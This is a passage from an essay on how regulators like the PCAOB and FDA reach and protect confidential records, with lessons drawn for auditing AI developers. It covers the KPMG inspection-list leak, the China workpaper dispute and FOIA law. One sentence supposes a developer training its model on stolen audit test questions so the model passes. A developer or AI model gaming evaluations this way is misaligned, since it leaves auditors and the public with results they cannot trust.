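A hypothetical company sells $500 million of industrial pumps a year and promises to repair any that break. In the past, repairs have cost 4 percent of sales. This year management says that a redesigned seal will halve failures, so it sets aside 2 percent for repairs, or $10 million instead of $20 million. The company reports a profit of $40 million, but at the old rate it would have reported $30 million.

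A PCAOB inspector picks this audit and starts with the summary of risks in the file. The auditors had marked the repair estimate as a significant risk and planned to test management's assumption about the new seal. In the results, the inspector finds a spreadsheet in which the auditors checked management's arithmetic, a memo from management about the redesign, and a note of a phone call in which the head of engineering said 2 percent was reasonable. All of this comes from people at the company. Nothing shows that the auditors looked at test data or repair claims for the new pumps.

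The file also contains an email from a junior auditor who noticed that early claims on the redesigned pumps were close to the old rate. The team was right to keep the email, but the file contains no response to it.

When the inspector asks about this, the partner in charge says the team examined the engineering tests at the client's offices. Under AS 1215, an oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not persuasive evidence on its own. If the partner can produce the test results and other records from the time showing that the team analyzed them, the problem may be only poor documentation. If the partner has only memory to rely on, the inspector will probably conclude that the auditors lacked the evidence to support their opinion.

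The PCAOB sends the firm a written comment, and the firm replies. If the reply does not resolve the problem, the audit is likely to appear in Part I.A, with a letter in place of the client's name. The firm must also decide what further work the audit needs. Even if it now obtains the claims data and finds that 2 percent was about right, the deficiency will remain, because it concerns what the auditors knew when they signed. If the proper figure was 4 percent, the company may have to correct its published accounts. If inspectors find auditors accepting management's word in several of the firm's audits, they may criticize the firm's quality control in Part II.

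An FDA inspector looking into a weak tablet can go to the laboratory's original data. The PCAOB inspector in this case works mainly from what the auditors collected. If the company had given the auditors forged claims data and they had analyzed it carefully, their file could still have looked excellent. Inspecting auditors is therefore a good way to find those who don't look hard enough, but it will often miss companies that fool them.

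### The dispute over workpapers in China

The PCAOB inspects registered firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, including foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For years it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese rules from 2009 required workpapers for overseas listings to stay on the mainland and restricted the transfer of anything involving state secrets. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding workpapers, and the firms argued that Chinese law prevented them from complying. A revised Chinese securities law, in force from March 2020, barred people and organizations from giving documents on securities business to parties abroad without official approval.

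In the 13 months to September 2021, according to the PCAOB, 15 registered firms based in mainland China or Hong Kong audited 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

Congress put pressure on the companies through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign authority was preventing full inspections, the SEC would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that had used the affected auditors throughout. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* notes that the ban would also cover over-the-counter trading, so a company could not avoid it by delisting. The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021, and the SEC then identified more than 170 companies at risk. Most of them had no say in their government's secrecy policy, but China would lose a good deal if its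 companies could no longer raise money in New York.

In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB had three conditions for full access (PCAOB, 2022). It had to be free to choose which firms, audits and possible violations to inspect or investigate, without consulting Chinese authorities. Its staff had to see complete workpapers, with nothing blacked out, and keep what they needed. They also had to be able to interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

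The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They chose types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned enterprises. The PCAOB reported that it received everything it asked for, on time and without redactions. It also arranged two separate document transfers to check that copies would reach it. Yiu reports in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records* that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

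On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. Its chair, Erica Williams, warned that this was not a "clean bill of health" for the accounting firms, CFO Dive reported. The inspection reports, published in May 2023, supported her warning. Seven of the eight audits had deficiencies serious enough to be listed in Part I.A of the reports, including all four at KPMG Huazhen. The PCAOB had earlier described the number and type of problems as consistent with first inspections elsewhere. The results show that the closed files contained the kind of problem inspections are supposed to find, but eight audits, chosen partly because they were sensitive, are too few to estimate how common bad audits were in China.

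In November 2023, the PCAOB fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Staff at two of the firms, both in the PwC network, had shared answers to internal training tests. The third firm, Haoxin, had issued a clean opinion on Gridsum one day after Gridsum hired it. Williams said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that Haoxin had done little work of its own and had relied mainly on the previous auditor's draft workpapers. The PCAOB barred Haoxin from taking new clients and required it to pay for an independent monitor.

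The access is not permanent. Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two in December 2022, and the PCAOB can make a new finding of obstruction whenever it meets resistance. In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls this the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB head in the four years since the agreement, and reports that the US side insisted it would not lower its standards there.

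AI companies may also keep records in several countries, and some governments may treat model weights or security tests as state secrets. A contract between a developer and an auditor can't override a state secrets law. The Chinese case suggests that a government that can shut foreign companies out of a valuable market can sometimes get another government to apply such a law differently, though the PCAOB sought access for more than a decade before it succeeded.

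### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate. Enforcement slowed after Williams left that July. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before Williams's departure and five afterward. Penalties for the year totaled $17.6 million, of which $17.3 million came under Williams.

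The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, and in January 2026 it chose Logothetis to lead the board. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4 percent from 2025 (Atkins, 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still review (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The accompanying plan for 2026 to 2030 would concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, which might leave less attention for auditors whose careless work has not yet hurt anyone.

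The PCAOB still uses its power over registration. In November 2026, it moved to revoke the registrations of 97 accounting firms. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) calls this the largest mass revocation in the board's history. A new standard on firms' quality control, which the board amended in September, is due to take effect on December 15.

Inspections are also about to change. Logothetis calls modernizing them the board's top priority and has set up an advisory council on the subject. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that in April he proposed using accounting firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients and areas of the accounts, which he said could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. Firms know their clients better than inspectors can, so the information should be useful. But firms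 currently cannot influence which of their audits are inspected. If their risk ratings start to guide that choice, a firm could hide a weak audit by rating the client as safe, unless the PCAOB continues to pick some audits that the firm considers low-risk.

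## What keeps the disclosed secrets secret, and has it held?

FDA inspectors leave a factory with copies of its records, and PCAOB inspectors keep what they need from accounting firms' files. US law tries to stop this material from spreading by punishing people who reveal it and by exempting it from the rules that open government files to the public. The duty to keep quiet comes from different places for different readers:

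| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Section 301(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Anyone who acquires information through the FDA's inspections or applications | Using a secret method or process for personal advantage, or revealing it outside the department, the courts and Congress |
| Section 301(y)(2) of the same Act | Private reviewers accredited by the FDA | Disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information without the owner's written consent |
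| Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Federal employees and a few others who work for agencies | Disclosing trade secrets and many other business facts without legal authority |
| Accountants' professional code | Private auditors | Disclosing a client's confidential information without its consent, with exceptions such as a valid subpoena |

Section 301(j), as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, protects only trade secrets about a "method or process". It would cover the recipe for a drug's active ingredient but not the news that the FDA is about to reject the drug. The section bans using such a secret for personal gain as well as revealing it, so an inspector who used a secret process to start a rival business would break the law even without telling anyone.

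The Trade Secrets Act covers far more information, including a company's operations, profits and losses, but it punishes only disclosure. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), an offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The Act also applies to official decisions, so an agency's leaders need legal authority to publish a trade secret, even if they think the public should see it.

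Prosecutions for disclosing confidential information are rare. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal cases, lists two for fiscal 2026 on its page *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. That could mean officials keep secrets well, or that leaks are hard to trace.

The rule for accredited reviewers is probably the most useful precedent for AI audits, since the Trade Secrets Act does not cover most people outside the government. The FDA can also give confidential business information to contractors who need it for their work, but the U.S. Code's *Confidential information* requires the agency to impose conditions on them first. A law that sent private auditors into AI companies would have to include its own secrecy duty or rely on contracts.

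### What the public can request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Many requesters are businesses looking for information about other businesses. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else.

For 45 years, courts usually asked whether releasing commercial information would cause its owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether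 the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would still have required some harm.

The ruling made it easier for agencies to withhold records, and the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that companies might become more willing to supply them. But to withhold a record, an agency must still foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, under a 2016 amendment to FOIA. In a case about the FDA's approval of a drug for a neuromuscular disease, agencies released more than 45,000 pages, some redacted. According to Justia's *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022), the appeals court decided that the protected interest is the company's commercial or financial one.

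The government had argued, circularly, that releasing a confidential record harms its confidentiality. SMU's *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning* reports that the court required evidence that release would hurt the company's business. The journalist who had requested the records still lost, because the court found enough evidence of commercial harm.

When the FDA releases an inspection report, it redacts trade secrets, other confidential business information and details that could identify patients. If it isn't sure whether something is confidential, it can ask the company. The redactions can remove what a reader most wants to know, such as the name of a drug made on contaminated equipment that the report describes in detail.

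### Keeping inspection files out of court

Accountants' duty of confidentiality stops them from sharing a client's secrets on their own initiative, but it doesn't protect their workpapers from the government. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court let the tax authorities demand an auditor's papers on a client's possible tax debts. The company argued that clients would stop being frank with auditors. The Court answered that an auditor of public companies owes loyalty first to investors, and that companies still had to be candid if they wanted an unqualified opinion.

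Congress gave stronger protection to the PCAOB's inspection files. Under Section 105(b)(5) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, documents that the PCAOB prepares or receives for an inspection or investigation are confidential and privileged. Shareholders who sue an accounting firm can't get them through the court, and nobody can get them from a federal agency under FOIA. The PCAOB can share them with the SEC and, under certain conditions, with prosecutors and other regulators, who must also keep them confidential. The protection ends if the material is disclosed in a public proceeding.

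The privilege covers what the inspector and the firm say to each other, not the underlying facts. Shareholders can still seek the original workpapers from the firm, but they can't get the inspector's comment that the work on page 40 was inadequate, or the firm's reply. Without this protection, a firm's lawyers would probably vet every answer to an inspector as possible evidence in a later lawsuit. AI developers also face lawsuits, so without similar protection their lawyers could be expected to do the same.

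The PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality control can stay private for much longer than the year the firm has to fix the problems. In October 2011, the PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte from an inspection report dated May 2008. Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms made public. For more than three years, companies had been hiring Deloitte without knowing that the PCAOB had criticized its supervision.

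### How a drug master file works

Drug makers often buy an active ingredient from a supplier that wants to keep its manufacturing process secret from customers. The FDA needs to know the process because a change of solvent, for example, could leave a new impurity in the tablets. The supplier can describe the process to the FDA in a drug master file without disclosing it to the drug maker.

The supplier sends the file directly to the FDA, though no law requires the supplier to submit one. Johnson's *Letters of Authorization* (2026) explains that the file can cover the manufacturing process, the factories and the quality control methods. The FDA does not approve the file. According to the agency's *Drug Master Files Guidelines*, it reviews the technical contents only when an application depends on the file.

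The supplier then writes a letter of authorization for each customer. The letter identifies the file, the customer, and the product, process or factory that the customer may rely on. The supplier puts one copy in the file, and the customer includes another in its application to sell the drug. The FDA will not consult the file for that application without the letter, even if the supplier and the customer are the same company.

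An FDA reviewer can now read the application and the file together. If the reviewer finds a problem in the file, the FDA sends the details to the supplier and tells the drug maker only the general subject. The supplier must amend the file when anything in it changes. Under the FDA's *Letter of Authorization*, a template for suppliers, the supplier must also tell the drug maker in writing that something has changed.

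Under this arrangement, a drug maker's application can fail because of information in a supplier's file that the drug maker cannot see. Johnson, who supervises reviewers at the FDA, gives a hypothetical example. A supplier's file lists two factories, one of which the FDA has never inspected. The drug maker buys only from the other factory, but the FDA assumes that it uses everything in the file and rejects the application. The supplier then has to write a new letter naming the factory the drug maker uses.

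European regulators compromise by dividing the file into a restricted part, which only they see, and an open part with the information the drug maker needs to take responsibility for its product. AI has similar supply chains, since many companies build products on another developer's model. The developer could show its safety records to the auditor of such a product without giving them to the company that sells it. But if the auditor found a serious flaw in the model, that company would need to know enough to protect its users.

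### When the government has to pay for a secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that this can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to use the data when it considered other companies' applications, and to publish some of it. The law on this had changed twice, and the Court gave a different answer for each period:

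| When Monsanto submitted the data | The law on secrecy at the time | Would using or publishing the data be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No rule on whether the EPA could publish or reuse test data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish a designated trade secret, or use it for another company's application without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
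| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could use data for other applications after a fixed period, and could publish most health and safety data | No |

The Court based its reasoning on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. In the middle period, the government had explicitly guaranteed secrecy, and Monsanto had relied on that guarantee. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and still chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides.

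For the earliest period, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court replied that the Act penalizes only disclosures that the law has not authorized, that Congress could always authorize more, and that a company in a heavily regulated industry should have expected it to do so.

Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only claim compensation, not stop the EPA from using the data. A legislature can therefore reduce the legal risk by deciding, before companies hand anything over, what it might want to publish. A broad promise of secrecy will make companies more comfortable, but breaking it later could be expensive. Private inspection carries much less of this risk than publication.

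It isn't clear how far this reasoning extends to AI. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product, in this case raisins, as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. An AI developer would argue that its model is more like raisins, and a regulator would disagree and compare it to pesticides. A federal appeals court had struck down a Massachusetts law before *Horne* that required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. xAI has already made a takings argument against a California law on disclosing training data.

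### The FDA chemist who traded on drug approvals

The legal protections depend on the people allowed to see the secrets. Cheng Yi Liang had worked as a chemist at the FDA since 1996 and could use its password-protected system for tracking drug applications. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for Insider Trading*, between July 2006 and March 2011 he bought a company's shares when he saw that its application was going well, and bet that they would fall when it was going badly. He traded through the accounts of relatives and acquaintances, and made or saved $3,776,152.

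Financial disclosure forms are a weak check on someone who is already willing to commit fraud. *Chemist Sentenced to Prison for Insider Information* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that an FDA chemist traded in more than 25 companies. The FDA required him to report his investments and income annually, and he left these trades out every year. They earned him about $1.04 million in 2009 alone.

Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements. The secrecy laws fit his conduct badly because he used information about regulatory decisions, not a manufacturing process, and profited more by trading on it than by revealing it. The Trade Secrets Act would not have covered an official who traded on such information without revealing it to anyone. An AI auditor who learned that a developer was about to delay a major model could make money in the same way.

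A password requirement would not have stopped Liang, since he had a password. Giving reviewers access only to the applications they were working on might have reduced the damage, and so might checking for employees who repeatedly looked up other people's cases. Neither measure stops an employee from telling someone else what they know. Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading Bull's-Eye* mentions another case, in which the SEC accused a former FDA official who was secretly working for a hedge fund of tricking an ex-colleague into sharing information about a generic drug.

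### KPMG's list of coming inspections

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. In the 2013 round, inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits they examined. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how the firm tried to improve its results.

In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. He brought confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. The list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked most of the workpapers, but some of the partners in charge of those audits could still prepare their answers.

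KPMG got the next year's list earlier. In March 2016 a PCAOB inspection leader, angry about missing a promotion, called a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its opinions on those clients' accounts but was still within the 45 days auditors then had to assemble their files. Senior staff reviewed the workpapers for seven banks on the list and suggested changes, telling colleagues this was part of a routine program.

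The PCAOB then found nothing to criticize in how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where its audits had been persistently weak, and cited two of the audits as examples of good work. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six of them. The comparison is not exact because the banks were different, but it suggests that a few weeks' notice was enough to make the inspections close to worthless.

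The PCAOB did not discover the scheme itself. In 2017 KPMG received a list of 47 audits, and a partner who was warned about one of them became suspicious. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty that also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the former head of KPMG's audit practice $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff.

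The criminal cases collapsed because prosecutors had used the federal wire fraud law, which requires the defendant to have sought money or property. In 2022, in a case about government information leaked to hedge funds, a federal appeals court ruled that confidential regulatory information is not property under that law. One judge dissented, warning that insiders could now sell such information "to the highest bidder" (WTOP, *Divided appeals court rejects 4 insider trading convictions*, 2022). Prosecutors then conceded that the PCAOB's lists had value only in regulation (Law360, *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*).

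By March 2024 courts had thrown out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, and the government had dropped its cases against two others. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that one of the four had already served eight months in prison. The Trade Secrets Act would have been little help, because PCAOB staff are not federal employees and the lists were the regulator's secrets, not a company's.

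AI auditors will have secrets of their own, such as the questions in tests they have not yet run. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to pass. A confidentiality law that covered only the developer's information would not protect the auditors' secrets.

### Stolen email at a bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, including some of the largest. On February 11, 2025, it learned that an administrative account was interacting with staff mailboxes in unusual ways (OCC, 2025). An intruder had been using the account to read the agency's email. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said it was still determining what the intruder had seen.

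WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* says the breach affected more than 100 email accounts and about 150,000 messages between May 2024 and February 2025. The June 2023 date given in press reports may be the date of the oldest messages rather than the start of the break-in. American Banker's *OCC falls victim to major cybersecurity breach* reported that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

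OCC examiners had put confidential findings in emails and attachments, and these had piled up where one compromised account could reach them, so the breach did not require any employee to leak information. Criminal penalties for officials don't prevent this kind of breach, and the banks that supplied the information could not have prevented it either, however good their own security.

The breach also seems to have damaged cooperation. According to a secondhand account, BeyondMachines' *U.S. Treasury's Comptroller reports email breach exposed sensitive financial institution data*, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon cut back on sending information to the OCC electronically. For AI auditors, the breach is a reason to leave with notes on the most sensitive files instead of copies, even though later reviewers would then depend on the developer for the originals.

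There is no public evidence that a competitor obtained a manufacturing process or other technical secret in any of these cases. The two older regimes have handled such secrets for decades, so this is mildly reassuring about them. But a company that stole a process through an inspector would have every reason to keep quiet about it, so thefts could have gone unnoticed.

### Does the FDA keep too much secret?

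The law professors Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argue in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021) that the FDA keeps too much secret and should disclose far more of its data on drugs and vaccines. Companies choose which trial results to publish and how to describe them, while the FDA sees a much fuller record. If outside researchers can't check that record, doctors have to trust the company's account and the agency's judgment.

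Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling, is a common example. Independent reviewers spent years trying to get the full trial reports. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of the hospital.

Morten and Kapczynski think the FDA could release much more without new legislation. The FDA's own definition of a trade secret covers how a company makes a product, so most clinical results fall outside it. Where publication would help competitors, the agency could instead give the data to researchers who accept enforceable limits on how they use it.

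Drug companies reply that trial data cost a lot to produce, and that a rival could use them to plan its own trials or seek approval in another country. They also worry that outsiders could identify patients or draw alarming conclusions from bad analyses. In 2013, the industry's associations in the United States and Europe adopted principles under which companies share data with qualified researchers on request. This answers part of the complaint, but companies still have a large say in who checks their work.

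Experience in Europe and Canada weakens the claim that publication would do serious damage. The European Medicines Agency began publishing clinical reports on newly approved drugs in 2016, with some redactions, and Health Canada followed in 2019. Companies still apply to sell their drugs in both places. That doesn't rule out a smaller effect on which trials they run.

The dispute has been sharpest over the FDA's rejection letters, in which it explains why it won't approve a drug in its present form. For a long time, the agency generally left it to companies to tell the public about these letters. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The press releases included only 14 percent of the FDA's statements about deficiencies. In seven letters, the FDA raised concerns about higher death rates among patients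 who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned them.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters. Critics pointed out that the letters concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and that many were already public. In September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and said it would publish new ones promptly. It still redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

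The September decision was the bigger change. A long-standing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) prevents the FDA from revealing even that an unapproved application exists, unless that is already public. Companies can object that a letter shows competitors which problems to avoid and gives only the FDA's side of an argument that may still be going on. Those are real drawbacks, but they are hard to weigh against deaths that a press release left out.

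Congress took a middle position on pesticides in 1978, in the law that the Supreme Court considered in the Monsanto case. The law let the public see health, safety and environmental data but kept manufacturing processes secret unless the EPA found that disclosing them was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also barred the agency from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A similar rule for AI would make the results of safety tests public and keep training methods secret. It would also need an exception for test results that would be dangerous to publish, such as a model's working instructions for a weapon, even if they had no commercial value.

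## Does access to records find what matters?

Showing records to outsiders burdens a company even if nothing leaks, and the burden is justified only if the outsiders find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Whether they do is hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of bad audits or bad drugs to compare with what inspectors find. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs, such as whether auditors behave differently once someone can read their files.

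### Auditors within and beyond the PCAOB's reach

For years, some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, which gave researchers a comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies that file accounts with the SEC and whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the coming year. They also reported more material weaknesses, which are serious gaps in the controls meant to keep errors out of the accounts, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found a benefit in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

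However, governments chose whether to admit the inspectors, and countries that admitted them may also have stricter courts or more careful accountants. The measures are also indirect. More warnings could mean that auditors caught more failing companies, or that they warned about healthy ones to protect themselves.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied audits the PCAOB had no power to inspect. Their sample covered companies from 55 countries that used PCAOB-registered auditors but were not listed in the United States. Audit quality, again measured indirectly, improved after an auditor's first inspection by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. This suggests that the auditors changed how they worked in general and did not just tidy the files that inspectors might open.

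*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examined audits of companies' internal controls in the United States. When the PCAOB found more deficiencies in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm later reported more failures in its clients' controls, including at clients whose accounts contained errors. It also charged higher fees, which fits with doing more work. DeFond and Lennox had reasons to expect no effect. The PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so fixing the problems it finds might do little for the rest, and an auditor who becomes stricter risks losing clients.

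*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) tests whether investors trusted companies' reported earnings more once the PCAOB began overseeing their auditors. If a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price usually rises, and it should rise more if investors trust the figure. Oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor, the end of their financial year and the inspection schedule, so the study could compare companies already covered with those still waiting. This helps separate the effect of inspections from that of Congress's other accounting reforms in the same years. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once oversight began, and trading around annual reports increased. These results measure investors' trust in the figures, which could rise without the figures becoming more accurate.

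All this is fairly good evidence that auditors take more care when someone may read their files. It is much weaker evidence about whether they catch a client determined to deceive them.

### What a deficiency rate measures

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that had deficiencies serious enough for Part I.A of the reports:

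| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency does not always mean there is a misstatement, because the auditor may lack evidence for a figure that turns out to be correct, as in the invented case of the pump maker.

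These rates also do not apply to all of a firm's work. The PCAOB picks most audits because they look risky, so BDO's 34 percent does not mean that a third of all its audits were deficient. The Center for Audit Quality correctly states in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, although the center represents the audit industry and has an interest in saying so.

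For the four largest firms together, the rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is skeptical. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and the post puts the odds of so large a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement but nothing comparable this time. The new reports also came out after the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board.

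The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors chose different audits to review. Inspectors' comments and firms' replies are confidential, so outsiders can't settle the question. Firms may also have learned what inspectors look for, presumably by legitimate means, unlike KPMG, which stole the list of audits to be inspected.

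Inspectors find problems more often at smaller firms and in more specialized audits. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of audits in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025.

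### How much the FDA gets to see

The FDA's main difficulty is reaching enough plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, has reported on this problem for years. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the FDA carried out 1,065 drug plant inspections in fiscal 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019. At the start of 2024, it had about 4,700 plants to cover, 58 percent of them abroad.

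The FDA blamed a shortage of investigators. Between late 2021 and mid-2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost as many. Seven of the nine positions in its China office were vacant. Investigators may spend three-quarters of their time traveling, and GAO says a new one can take two or three years to train. In March 2026, *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the agency had just over 200 drug inspectors and hoped to add about 45. The agency was no longer managing to visit plants every two years for routine surveillance.

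Coverage has since recovered somewhat. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 routine and for-cause inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 the year before, though nearly all of the increase was in the United States. The 2025 total is about one inspection for every five of the 5,953 sites on the agency's list. That list includes 1,704 makers of medical gases, a category that earlier reports left out.

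The results also seem to depend on who reads the records. In 2024 a House committee complained that some FDA inspectors consistently found problems at foreign plants while others found none, according to ECA Academy's *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* (2024). The committee suspected that the inspectors differed widely in skill and thoroughness.

Inspections seem to do some good where they happen. Research described by the University of Illinois's Gies College of Business (2025) found that plants with bad inspection results were less likely to have drug shortages later. The researchers think the plants fixed their processes. Some might have improved anyway, since a plant inspected at its worst has more room to get better than worse.

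Inspection coverage is far thinner for clinical trials. In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1 percent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The estimate is old, and the FDA prioritizes sites that matter to a pending application, so it probably checks more than 1 percent of the evidence behind new drugs. But a hospital that invented a patient's results would have had little reason to expect an inspection. Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024) reports a later GAO finding that trial inspections had dropped and that most took place in the United States, although about two-thirds of the clinical research came from abroad.

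In an FDA pilot, inspectors found more problems when the agency obtained a plant's records before visiting, but they did not finish any sooner, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings*. This would make sense if the records helped inspectors decide where to look. Requesting records can also help a small staff check plants that no inspector has visited. In fiscal 2024 the FDA put 75 sites on import alert for quality reasons, which lets it stop their products at the border. The FDA Group, a consulting firm, says that records requests contributed to more than 60 percent of these alerts, and that 40 percent of the alerts were for sites the agency had never inspected.

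Reading records remotely is weaker than visiting in person. Most of the trial inspectors who spoke to GAO considered it inferior, partly because a company could edit or create documents after receiving the request.

### Ranbaxy's stability tests

Ranbaxy was one of India's largest drug makers and sold many generic drugs in the United States. In 2004, after the World Health Organization found problems with test data for the company's AIDS drugs, Ranbaxy's head of research asked an employee named Dinesh Thakur to check the rest of its data. Thakur's team found that the company had been inventing results for drugs it sold in dozens of countries. The findings went to a committee of the board. Thakur left the company in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

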